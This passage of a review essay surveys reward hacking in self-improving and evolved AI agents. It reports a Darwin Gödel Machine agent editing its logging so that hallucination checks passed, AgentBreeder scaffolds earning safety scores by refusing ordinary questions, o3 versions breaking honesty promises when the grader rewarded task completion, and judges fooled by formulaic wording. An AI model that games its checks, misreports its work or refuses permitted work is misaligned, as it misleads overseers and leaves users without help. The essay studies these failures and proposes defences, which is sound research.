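Zhang and colleagues report that objective hacking occurred more often when the agents could see the checking functions. This is some evidence that knowledge of the check shaped the edits in those runs, since visibility should have made no difference if every hack were an accident. But they give no rate or number of runs for either condition, and Sakana AI reports only that real solutions occurred "in many instances" and marker removal "in some cases". These descriptions are too vague to show whether hiding the code prevents most hacking or only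 a little.

Hiding the functions did not prevent node 114. The concealment was incomplete because the markers were in code that the agent could read and edit, and the agent's instructions mentioned them.

### Scores that do not predict descendants

Zhang and colleagues chose parent agents by benchmark score, reasoning that self-modification is itself a coding task, so a better coder should be better at improving itself. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption and found only weak support for it.

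After each search finished, they compared the score used to choose each parent with the best score that any of its descendants reached. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation was 0.285 on a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.383 on Polyglot, where 1 would be perfect prediction and 0 none. An agent's own score therefore accounted for about 8% and 15% of the variation in its descendants' success, based on the squared correlations. The correlations for SICA, another self-improving coding agent, were also low, at 0.444 and 0.274.

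The structure of the family tree partly explains this. The starting agent usually has one of the lowest scores in the archive, yet the best evolved agent is always among its descendants. More generally, an agent's best descendant is at least as good as the best descendant of any of its children, even if those children outscore it. This lowers the correlation wherever scores rise over the generations, so the figures probably understate how well a score predicts the quality of an agent's descendants when the search chooses between agents of the same generation.

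The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates a potential parent by the share of attempted tests that the agent and all its descendants passed. When Wang and colleagues tested how well this figure predicts success, they left out the branch containing the best descendant to keep the comparison fair. The correlations were 0.778 and 0.626. The gain in the final agents was small. With the same starting agent and number of evaluations, the new method's best agent solved 34 of the 60 SWE-bench tasks and the Darwin Gödel Machine's solved 32. The clearer gain was in computing time, 517 processor-hours against 1,231, though some of that came from running evaluations and edits in parallel.

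The assumption holds less well outside coding. *Hyperagents* tested agents that a customised Darwin Gödel Machine had evolved to review papers and design rewards for robots. When these agents were made to build new agents for grading mathematics, the median test score was still zero after 50 iterations. Agents that had been free to rewrite their own improvement procedure reached 0.63 in the same experiment.

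Judging whole families makes the search less short-sighted, but it does not protect against objective hacking because the family score still consists of benchmark results. If an agent found an exploit like node 114's, its children would inherit it and raise the whole family's score.

### What the developers propose

Zhang and colleagues ran every agent in a sandbox with strict time limits and kept a complete record of each agent's ancestry and what each edit changed. Sakana AI credits this record with quickly exposing the removal of the markers. The removal was easy to detect because a perfect score after two modifications was suspicious and the edit was short enough to read in a minute. *Hyperagents* warns that self-modifying systems could eventually change faster than people can audit them.

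Another suggestion is to include safety and transparency in the criteria that agents evolve to meet. The experiment on invented tool use tested this on a small scale. It produced node 96, which is encouraging, but node 114 scored higher. Any measure of honesty used in the score is still a proxy, so an agent can improve its score without becoming more honest.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest exploring a part of the system that the agent cannot modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest, but they have not built it. Node 114 indicates what such a part would need to contain. The agent was already unable to change the scoring functions, but it controlled the log format they depended on. An unmodifiable evaluator that relied on the same logs would have produced the same wrong score. The protected part would also have to run the tools and keep its own record of the calls, so that a check could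 compare the model's claims with what had happened.

The agents already cannot modify the archive or the rule for choosing parents. The 2025 paper imposed this restriction because of the cost of computing, and Zhang and colleagues present lifting it as promising future work. *Hyperagents* fixes both parent selection and evaluation in its main experiments, citing safety as one reason, while *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents.

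To counter evaluation gaming in general, *Hyperagents* recommends varied tests that developers refresh periodically, complementary metrics, held-out tests and human oversight. It did not measure how well any of these prevents hacking, and it acknowledges that agents can still game the score used in the search even if they never see the final test tasks. New tasks would not have exposed node 114 if the same function had scored them, because an agent without markers passes that check on any task. A second metric could have caught it only if it used evidence that the agent did not produce itself.

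## AgentBreeder: evolved agent teams that scored as safe by refusing to answer

If an agent can raise one score with a trick, a developer can add a second score that the trick would lower. *AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) tested this idea by evolving scaffolds for both capability and safety. One evolved scaffold scored 95.2% on safety, compared with 40.8% for the safest hand-designed one, but it achieved this score by refusing to answer questions.

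### How the search selects scaffolds

An AgentBreeder scaffold is a Python program that makes several calls to a language model and gives each call a role, such as physics expert or critic. The search starts from seven hand-designed scaffolds, called seeds, including one in which several copies of the model debate the answer. In each generation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes ten new scaffolds, either by changing an existing scaffold according to a short, randomly chosen instruction or by combining two existing ones. It changes a single scaffold twice as often as it combines two. The scaffolds run on a cheaper model, GPT-4o mini.

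Every new scaffold gets a capability score and a safety score. The capability score comes from one of three benchmarks: DROP, which asks questions about a passage of text; MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects; or GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. Rosser and Foerster ran a separate search for each benchmark. The safety score is the share of safe responses to harmful requests that use known tricks to get past a model's safety training. A language model judges each response against yes-or-no questions drawn from the principles Anthropic published for its Claude models.

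The program then groups scaffolds with similar names and code, and picks parents from the Pareto front of each group. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of candidates that no other candidate dominates. Suppose a group contains four scaffolds:

| Scaffold | Capability | Safety | On the Pareto front? |
|---|---|---|---|
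| A | 80 | 30 | Yes |
| B | 70 | 60 | Yes |
| C | 65 | 50 | No, because B is better on both |
| D | 30 | 95 | Yes |

A developer who added the two scores would choose B, and one who counted safety double would choose D. The front keeps A, B and D as possible parents, so the developer can decide later how to weight the scores. Selecting within groups also protects unusual designs, since each scaffold competes only with similar ones.

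AgentBreeder has three modes. Blue mode selects for high capability and high safety. Red mode selects for high capability and low safety, to find out how dangerous a capable scaffold can be. The third mode selects for capability alone and serves as a comparison.

### The scaffold that refused

The blue-mode search on GPQA produced the scaffold with the 95.2% safety score. Rosser and Foerster found that some scaffolds used a trivial solution, such as replying "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" to any question outside their domain. The judge marks such replies as safe because they contain nothing harmful.

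The capability score didn't prevent this. A scaffold that refuses exam questions should score poorly, but the refusing scaffold got 31.2% on GPQA, the same as the simplest seed. The benchmark was so hard for GPT-4o mini that scores had little room to drop. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing earns about 25%, and no seed scored above 32.4%.

A scaffold could also distinguish the two tests by the required answer format, which AgentBreeder gives it along with each question. GPQA requires a single letter, while the safety prompts call for a longer reply. Rosser and Foerster report that the search tended to find trivial safe responses for questions that call for longer replies. A scaffold that answers multiple-choice questions and responds to everything else with an apology can score well on both tests. Ofria's digital organisms got past their filter in a similar way, by replicating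 slowly only when they received the test's inputs.

The instructions given to Claude may have made the hack easy to find. One of the safety instructions for changing a scaffold is to add a fail-safe that returns a default output when it detects unethical behaviour or harmful patterns. If the fail-safe is too sensitive, the scaffold also refuses harmless questions.

Rosser and Foerster exposed the refusals with a third score, helpfulness, which is a scaffold's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of harmless questions that people often get wrong. The seeds scored between 85.2% and 87.2%, and the refusing scaffold scored 49.6%. The search never selected on helpfulness, which was measured afterwards. When Rosser and Foerster picked the best scaffold from each run, they excluded those that had hacked the safety score.

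Refusal can inflate safety scores even in models that were not evolved. In *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026), GPT-5.4 resisted attacks better than any other base model in the main test. It also refused 45.0% of legitimate requests in Chinese, even after a check had confirmed their legitimacy, and completed only 27.5%. A developer who chose a model only for its resistance to attack would have picked GPT-5.4.

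### What the headline figure compares

In their abstract, Rosser and Foerster report an average safety gain of 79.4% in blue mode, "while maintaining or improving capability scores". The test results are more mixed. The first row for each run below shows the highest score any seed reached on each measure, so it combines results from several seeds.

| Run | Scaffold | Capability | Safety | Helpfulness |
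|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Best seed on each measure | 78.0% | 40.8% | 87.2% |
| DROP | Chosen as best | 62.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |
| MMLU | Best seed on each measure | 81.6% | 40.8% | 87.2% |
| MMLU | Chosen as best | 84.0% | 84.4% | 76.0% |
| GPQA | Best seed on each measure | 32.4% | 40.8% | 87.2% |
| GPQA | Chosen as best | 36.8% | 49.2% | 86.8% |
| GPQA | Most capable | 39.2% | 52.0% | 57.6% |
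| GPQA | Safest (the refusing scaffold) | 31.2% | 95.2% | 49.6% |

The three chosen scaffolds have an average safety score of 73.2%, which is 79.4% higher than the safest seed's 40.8%. On GPQA, the refusing scaffold would have counted as a 133% gain, while the one chosen instead counts as a 21% gain. If Rosser and Foerster had not checked for the hack and had kept the refusing scaffold, the average gain would have been 117%.

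However, not every run maintained capability. The chosen DROP scaffold is 16 points less capable than the best seed and less capable than six of the seven seeds. The chosen MMLU scaffold scored well on MMLU, but it is nine points less helpful than the least helpful seed, so refusals may explain part of its safety gain too. Only the GPQA scaffold kept both capability and helpfulness. Its safety gain was 8.4 points, but the margins of error on the two scores are 6.8 and 5.6 points, so even that gain could be due to chance.

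Rosser and Foerster also report that capability rose by as much as 21.0% on GPQA. The most capable scaffold in the run made that gain, and its helpfulness was 57.6%. The scaffold they chose as best gained about 14% in capability, which was again within the margin of error.

Another problem is that the seeds' scores changed between experiments. A seed that assigns roles to its agents scored 18.0% on safety in the blue-mode results. In red mode, which reverses the scoring, it gave unsafe responses 46.4% of the time, or a safety score of 53.6%. Sampling error cannot explain a difference that large. In the capability-only results, one seed scored 39.4% on GPQA and 55.6% on safety, both higher than the chosen GPQA scaffold's scores. Measured against 55.6%, the average safety gain would be 32%. Rosser and Foerster ran each search only once, so it is unknown how much the evolved scaffolds would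 vary between runs.

### Safety when the search ignores it or opposes it

Red mode models a developer who rewards unsafe behaviour by mistake. Rosser and Foerster ran it on DROP for ten generations without telling Claude to look for unsafe designs. The most harmful scaffold gave unsafe responses to 81.6% of the prompts and scored 67.7% on DROP, within the 62.6% to 74.9% range of the seed scaffolds.

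AgentBreeder concludes that unsafe scaffolds are easier to find than safe ones, because red mode needed half as many generations as blue mode. The results hardly support this. The simplest seed was already unsafe on 76.8% of the prompts, and the red-mode search added less than five points, which is within the margin of error. Blue mode moved safety by more than 40 points in two of its three runs.

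AgentBreeder's other conclusion, that a capability score can hide a safety problem, is better supported. The clearest evidence comes from two seeds that scored 74.9% and 73.1% on DROP, too close to tell apart. One gave unsafe responses 73.6% of the time and the other 46.4%, so a developer who looked only at DROP would have had no reason to prefer the safer one.

Rosser and Foerster concluded that selecting for capability alone had only a modest effect on safety and did not push it strongly in either direction. Compared with the seed that did best on the same capability benchmark, the evolved scaffold's safety score rose from 31.2% to 39.4% in the first run and from 17.8% to 58.0% in the second, and fell from 55.6% to 43.8% in the third. With only one run per benchmark and such unstable seed scores, these results show no consistent direction, but they don't show that the effect is small.

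In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) found that a similar search made an agent much less safe. They ran AFlow, a program that improves the sequence of steps an agent follows, for 20 rounds and scored the agent only on programming problems. The agent refused 36.3% of requests for harmful code before the search and 5.6% afterwards. The share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

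The evolved workflow looked harmless. It asked the model for three solutions, and a further step picked the best. When the request was malicious, that step tended to pick the most complete answer. In one case it chose a program that communicated with an attacker's server over one that only printed messages pretending to do so. When Shao and colleagues told the selection step to pay attention to safety, refusals rose only to 13.1%.

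Safety also fell when an agent accumulated lessons from its own work. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent summarise useful strategies from three rounds of SWE-bench tasks and kept those summaries in its input. Its refusal rate for harmful code dropped from 99.4% to 54.4%, although the model's weights had not changed. Telling the agent to treat the summaries as references and decide for itself raised the rate to 66.9%.

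The two studies may differ because their searches rewarded different skills. Writing complete programs is direct practice for writing complete malicious ones, whereas answering exam questions has less to do with the requests in AgentBreeder's safety test. This explanation is plausible, but neither study tested it. A third experiment, *Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026), falls between these two. It evolved coding scaffolds and judged the resulting programs by whether they worked and whether they resisted a known attack. When the search selected only for working programs, security on unfamiliar kinds of task fell by 3.4 points on one benchmark and 7.1 on another. With about 30 tasks in each test, those drops amount to roughly one task and two tasks, respectively.

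Shao and colleagues measured safety partly by refusals, so an agent that refused everything would have scored perfectly. This flaw mattered little in their experiments because nothing selected for refusals. A falling refusal rate meant that the agent had become more willing to write harmful code, and the rise in harmful output confirmed it. In AgentBreeder, the search rewarded the safety score directly, so refusing became an easy way to score well.

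### The case for several metrics

Adding a metric can close off an easy way to score well. Selecting for safety alone would favour a scaffold that refuses everything, while safe behaviour would earn no credit if only capability counted. *SafeSearch* (2025) gives direct evidence for making helpfulness a target. It trained search agents by reinforcement learning with rewards for safety and helpfulness. Without the helpfulness reward, the agent refused more than twice as often on 300 prompts designed to reveal excessive refusal.

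A minimum standard for usefulness can also work. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) evolved scaffolds to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads, and picked parents only from scaffolds that were still useful enough at their ordinary tasks. With 128 attempts at improvement, a Pareto search reduced the attackers' success rate to 9.3%, compared with 19.1% for picking parents at random from the same pool and 28.0% for a single line of descent. The single line of descent produced the largest number of useful candidates, 63 against 33 for the Pareto search, so usefulness alone did not lead to safety.

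The result depends as much on how the scores are combined as on how many there are. If Rosser and Foerster had added helpfulness to the other two scores, the refusing GPQA scaffold would still have won, with a total of 176.0 against 172.8 for the chosen scaffold, because its very high safety score outweighs the loss of helpfulness. They avoided this by excluding hacked scaffolds outright.

*Trust No Tool* (2026) offers a formula that penalises refusal more heavily. It applies to agents that must decide which tool calls to accept. If a is the percentage of malicious calls that the agent accepts and r is the percentage of normal calls that it rejects, the score is

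max(0, 100 − 2a − 1.5r).

An agent that rejects everything has a = 0 and r = 100, so it scores zero. A plain average of malicious calls blocked and normal calls accepted would give it 50. The weights reflect a judgement about how serious each error is, and a developer facing different consequences would need different weights.

Another option is to require both properties on the same task. An agent that writes working code on 60% of tasks and secure code on 60% might do both on 60% of them, or on as few as 20%. Yu and colleagues therefore report the share of tasks on which the code is both working and secure. When their search selected only for security, the share of secure programs rose from 56.7% to 66.7%, but the share that were both secure and working stayed at 46.7%, so the extra secure programs were ones that did not work. *MCP-SafetyBench* (2025), a benchmark for agents that use outside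 tools, applies the same principle by giving no credit for refusal alone. Its ideal agent notices that an attacker has tampered with a value, substitutes the right one and completes the task.

AgentBreeder could not measure this because its capability questions were harmless and its safety prompts were all harmful. No question tested usefulness and safety together, so a scaffold could score well by treating the two kinds of question differently.

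### The case against relying on them

A set of metrics is still a proxy. Adding the scores together produces a single reward, and Skalse and colleagues' theorem on hackability applies to it as to any other. Keeping the scores separate avoids choosing weights, but a Pareto front always preserves extreme candidates. The scaffold with the highest safety score stays on the front, however badly it does elsewhere, unless another scaffold ties with it on safety and is at least as good on everything else.

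Adding helpfulness as a third objective would not have removed the refusing scaffold from AgentBreeder's pool of parents, because it had the highest safety score in its run and so no other scaffold could dominate it. The two objectives the search used would also have favoured a worse scaffold over the one Rosser and Foerster chose. On the test results, the most capable GPQA scaffold beats the chosen one on both capability and safety, and would remove it from the Pareto front if they were in the same group. The chosen scaffold is better because of its helpfulness score, which is 29 points higher.

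*MOAE* (Jiang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also preserves extreme attempts, in this case while improving an agent's plan separately for each request. It scores each attempt on task performance, the quality of the steps taken and safety risk. In a travel-planning test with the Gemma model, the safest attempts cut the average risk score from 0.304 to 0.063, but the task score fell from 0.748 to 0.650. The DeepSeek model showed a similar trade-off. The system keeps such attempts during the search, but the attempt it finally returns must be no worse than the original on either task performance or safety. With this rule, both scores improved for all three models tested.

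A floor works only if it is set on the right measure. The refusing scaffold matched the simplest seed on GPQA, so a floor at that seed's capability would not have excluded it. A floor on helpfulness would have excluded it easily, but only if someone had thought to measure helpfulness. Deliberately attacking a benchmark before the search begins can reveal some of these missing measures.

*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) points out that even a score based on both refusing harmful requests and complying with harmless ones cannot detect an agent that uses more authority than a legitimate task needs. For instance, an agent asked to correct one customer's address might give itself permission to edit every record. It would still get full marks because it complied with a harmless request. Detecting the problem requires a record of what the agent did and a definition of what the task allowed.

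Even metrics that run the code to test whether it works and is secure can fail. Yu and colleagues let one search read the raw error messages from its grader and accept any new scaffold that did not reduce the share of working programs. The search produced a scaffold with a perfect score, in which all 30 programs worked and withstood the attack. But when Yu and colleagues read the code, they found that it was not secure. The scaffold had not tampered with the grader, which ran in isolation and restored its files before each evaluation. Yu and colleagues blame the acceptance rule, because it used scores from the same tasks the search was trying to improve on, and argue that any such rule needs checking against held-out tests.

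Measuring helpfulness could expose AgentBreeder's refusals partly because the search had never selected for it. If helpfulness became a target, as in *SafeSearch*, excessive refusal would probably become rarer, but the search might then produce scaffolds that raise the helpfulness score without being more helpful, and a developer would need another measure to notice. Anthropic (2026) uses separate measures to develop and check methods in a project where AI agents develop training methods against ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as making claims that a source does not support. The agents improve their methods on one set of safety benchmarks, and methods that significantly reduce capability are rejected. The project then tests the best method on a held-out benchmark and in open-ended audits. The best methods still significantly reduced the misbehaviour they targeted.

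A held-out measure is useful only as long as nobody selects on it. Rosser and Foerster measured helpfulness once, at the end of each run. A developer who reran the search until a scaffold passed the helpfulness check would be selecting on helpfulness too, and would need a new held-out measure.

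## How the gap between score and purpose grows with more optimisation

A developer who takes a held-out measure once, at the end of a search, learns whether the winning agent gamed its score. Taking it repeatedly during the search also shows when further optimisation stops helping and starts doing harm.

### True reward rises, then falls

Researchers first measured this gap carefully in language models that learn from human preferences. In this training, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers train the language model to score well with the reward model. For *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton needed more human comparisons than they could afford, so they replaced the people with a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its preferences as the true reward. They then trained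 proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate this "gold" model using its choices between pairs of answers (90,000 pairs in the main experiments).

Gao and his co-authors then optimised against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score, which amounts to a single round of evolutionary search. The other method was reinforcement learning. With both methods the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. These formulas fitted the gold score:

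Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gold score, set to zero for the starting model. The distance d measures how far optimisation has moved the model from its starting point. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n, that divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.4 for 10 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors counteract that rise. Both coefficients depend on the proxy and the optimisation method.

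The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, picking the best of 10 answers would gain 0.83, the best of 100 would gain 1.00, the best of 1,000 would gain 0.95, and the best of 60,000 would gain 0.66. In the reinforcement learning formula, the logarithm grows more slowly than d, so the decline comes later. Reinforcement learning had to move the model further than best-of-n did to achieve the same gain or cause the same damage.

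Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. They also showed that normally distributed noise could not have caused the fall in true quality because, as in the selection example, such noise slows the rise but doesn't reverse it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the fall happens because strong optimisation pushes a model towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, and superficial features dominate the scores of such outputs. This is Manheim and Garrabrant's extremal variant of Goodhart's law.

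Larger proxies and more preference data reduced the damage, but proxies that had seen fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point. Penalising the model for moving away from that point had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

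*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, when GPT-4's verdicts serve as the gold standard. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how far a developer should optimise, given the number of comparisons used to train the proxy.

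These curves are a limited guide to evolved agents. The gold standard was itself a model, so the experiments measured how far one model's preferences drift from another's. The curves are also smooth averages, so they would not have predicted the Darwin Gödel Machine's node 114, which reached a perfect score through one edit to its logging code.

### Visible and hidden tests for self-improving code

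*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR, looks for a similar gap in agents that optimise programs. It covers thousands of runs by three frontier models in five agent configurations. In each run, an agent revised a program over many steps, guided by its results on a public set of tasks. The researchers also scored the program on tasks the agent never saw. Some runs used Kernel-Bench, which tests writing efficient routines for graphics processors, and others used ALE-Bench, which tests improving algorithms for optimisation problems.

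In the study, a run counts as reward hacking if the program gained on the public tasks without gaining on the hidden ones. This was true of 73.8% of the Kernel-Bench runs and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench runs. The rate was 26.4% after 10 steps of optimisation and 57.8% after 100.

That definition covers ordinary overfitting and luck as well as cheating. An agent might tune a routine to the exact input sizes in the public tasks and gain nothing at other sizes. Or it might try 100 changes that make no real difference and keep the version with the best measured score. In the second case, the public score will almost certainly rise through random variation, while the hidden score is as likely to fall as to rise, so about half of such runs would count as reward hacking.

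The same calculation gives about 45% after 10 changes, so luck alone can't explain why the measured rate more than doubled. Part of the increase may still arise because a run can't count as reward hacking until its public score has improved, and more runs will have improved after 100 steps than after 10.

Whether an agent overfitted or cheated makes little difference to the user, since the program is no better than before, but a developer who wants to fix the problem needs to know which happened. More varied public tasks would reduce overfitting, but they would not stop an agent from tampering with the timer. Someone would have to read the programs to find out how often the tampering happened.

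The study also tested retrospection, in which the agent stops to criticise its own work, either at random moments or after a large jump in the public score. On Kernel-Bench, this lowered the hacking rate by 17 to 19 points in some cases. Subtracting that much from the average rate would still leave more than half of the runs counted as hacking. On ALE-Bench, retrospection did not consistently lower the rate, and in some settings the rate rose, possibly because the agent sees only the public results when it reviews its work and so lacks the evidence that would show a gain to be false.

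### Training on a judge's approval

Hidden tests work well for code because a program can check the results. For work that no program can check, developers often have a language model grade the answers. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, studied what happens when a model trains on such grades for a long time. They used grade-school mathematics, where they could track accuracy against known answers, but kept those answers out of the training.

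The model, Qwen3-4B, also served as its own judge. After solving a problem, it read the solution and answered "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". At first this worked about as well as training on the real answers, and accuracy rose from roughly 30% to over 90%.

Rentschler and Roberts then continued the training long after accuracy had levelled off. Accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic. Many repeated the final answer over and over, or included the claim that "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". The training had produced wording that triggered the judge's tendency to agree.

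Adding judges did not prevent the collapse. Rentschler and Roberts averaged the verdicts of four models, three of them from other developers and frozen during training. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy fell in the same way because the model learned wording that most of the judges accepted.

Showing the judge the right answers to some of the problems worked much better. Accuracy stayed stable with answers to 10% of the problems and declined only slightly with answers to 1%.

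The logarithm in the reward helps to explain why so few answers were enough. Suppose a judge without the answer says "Yes" to a persuasive wrong solution with probability 0.99 and to an honest correct one with probability 0.9. The wrong solution then gets about 0.1 more reward than the correct one. Suppose that when the judge has the answer, these probabilities are 0.001 and 0.99. The wrong solution then gets 6.9 less. At these values, persuasive wrong solutions stop raising the average reward once the judge has the answers to about 1.4% of the problems. The model also has no information about which problems these are, so it can't submit wrong solutions only for the others.

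Stopping the training before the collapse would also have kept accuracy high, but a developer needs known answers to tell when to stop, and these are harder to supply for honesty than for arithmetic. The judge would also remain just as easy to fool.

### What reward selects for

The exploit in that experiment was a set of phrases that worked on a few judges. Other models have learned exploits that suit their own training environments. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with deliberate loopholes, such as a way to tamper with the reward, and reports that models often learned to use them without being told to. These results do not show whether a model has learned separate tricks or a general habit of working out what the grader rewards. A model with the general habit would behave well under an accurate grader, but we could not predict from this how it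 would behave under a poor grader or with no grader at all.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this habit reward-seeking and measures it by how far a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change. Observing behaviour alone can't reveal it, because a reward-seeking model and one that follows its developers' intentions act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

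They therefore train one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader rewards one style of code and users prefer another. They train a second copy on documents with those preferences swapped. The more each copy writes in the style its own grader rewards, the more reward-seeking the model is. Documents that described only what the grader rewards would give an ambiguous result, because a model might reasonably infer that users want the same thing. Stating the preferences in the prompt would not work well either, because a capable model may recognise the test and change its behaviour.

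To check their method, Højmark and colleagues first trained models to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short coding tasks, the method correctly identified which party each model had been trained to please.

They then applied it to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capability and included no safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader, on average, across 14 coding tests. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and leadership, the results changed comparatively little over the run. Another test made the model choose between keeping an explicit promise to be honest and completing a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

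| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards completing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken the promise about as often before reading any of the documents, so they did not teach it to lie. But documents about a grader that rewarded honesty cut its rate of broken promises to 9%. The late version's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it believed would score well, much more than the early version's did.

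Training a model to cheat on tests appears to have a similar effect. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b trained this way shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, which were mostly coding. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the result on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. The amount or kind of training may explain the difference, but reinforcement learning does not automatically produce reward-seeking.

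*Physics of RL* hypothesises that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. If a model trains equally in 100 environments, a trick that works in only one of them can earn extra reward in 1% of the training, while a habit of working out what the grader checks could earn extra reward in all of it.

*Physics of RL* supports the hypothesis with a simple mathematical model. In that model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the training is varied enough. The variety required grows roughly as a power of the initial rarity.

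The o3 results fit this hypothesis but do not test it, because they compare early and late points in one training run. A direct test would train the same model in more and less varied environments, using the same amount of compute. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a mathematical framework that could help with such tests, because it quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more common.

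The argument for the hypothesis is also incomplete, because trying to do what the developers intend works in every environment too, and earns less than reward-seeking only where the grader is wrong. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of several motivations that training could favour, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. One reason for doubt is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model during training that an exploit is acceptable. A well-intentioned model can then use the exploit without losing reward.

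### A market that charged for words

Selection can lower quality even when the agents have no beliefs about the score. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up markets of 20 agents that all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their standing instructions. In each of 25 rounds, every agent received the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), and earned 100 units for submitting any answer. One market charged agents 1 unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote and ignored mistakes. Another charged nothing for tokens but fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer.

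Each agent began with 1,000 units. When an agent went bankrupt, the program picked one of the five most profitable survivors, had Claude reword that survivor's instructions, and gave the reworded instructions to a new agent. The agents never learned the payment rule. They had no memory and received no feedback, and the prompt for rewording did not mention the market. In a control condition without payments, the program replaced two agents at random each round. The table gives averages over ten runs of each condition.

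| Condition | Accuracy, first round to last | Tokens per answer, first round to last |
|---|---|---|
| Charge for each token | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| No payments | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

In the market that charged for tokens, an agent that wrote 309 of them lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in its fifth round. Agents that wrote less lasted longer and left more copies. The instructions that survived included "You are a silent calculator" and "Do not write a single word". A language model is much better at long multiplication when it writes out the steps, so the agents that used fewer tokens also got more answers wrong. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82.

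In the control condition, rewording alone tended, if anything, to make the agents wordier and more accurate, although the change was not statistically significant. Selection for fewer tokens therefore probably worked against this drift. In the market with fines, some of the rise in accuracy may have come from rewording.

Pilgrim and colleagues say the result looks somewhat like reward hacking, but that they specified no reward function and no agent was exploiting one. The outcome was also fairly predictable, because they picked arithmetic knowing that accuracy would depend on written working, and wrong answers earned as much as right ones. Real customers who check answers would stop buying from such agents. Where nobody checks, the same pressure could exist, since most developers pay for tokens.

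Pilgrim and colleagues leave markets that price both accuracy and tokens to later work, but their final averages give a rough estimate of the fine such a market would need. Agents from the market with fines wrote 283 more tokens per answer than agents from the market that charged for tokens, and made 84 fewer mistakes per 100 answers. At 1 unit per token, the more accurate agents would earn more only if the fine for each mistake were over 337 units, more than three times the payment for an answer.

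## Prompt optimisation under an AI judge in production

Developers also evolve agents' instructions deliberately, as a cheap way to improve the agents. In prompt optimisation, a language model repeatedly rewrites an agent's instructions, and a program scores the agent with each version and keeps the highest-scoring one. For tasks such as contract review, the score often comes from an AI judge, a language model that grades the agent's output. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes what went wrong over several months of running such loops in production.

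Wahi's field report covers ten sets of test cases. Nine come from contract review and compliance, and one tests how well a judge rates code quality. Wahi, the only author, cannot release the system, so nobody else can reproduce the numbers. All the agents and judges belong to one model family, each pass rate comes from a single run, and most of the sets have fewer than 20 cases. The report is good evidence that these failures happen, but not of how often they do.

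### Three failures

The code-quality judge rated software from 1 to 5 on qualities such as readability and robustness. A second model rewrote the judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to those of experts, and a program kept the version with the lowest average error. The original judge was off by 0.96 points on average.

In an early prototype, one rewrite replaced the scoring rubric with a placeholder. Without a rubric, the judge wrote prose with no ratings. The program that read its output hit an error, and an error handler filled in a 3 for every quality. The experts' ratings happened to be closer to 3 than to the original judge's scattered 4s and 5s, so the average error fell to 0.92. The selection program promoted the rewrite as the winner, and only a human audit caught the mistake.

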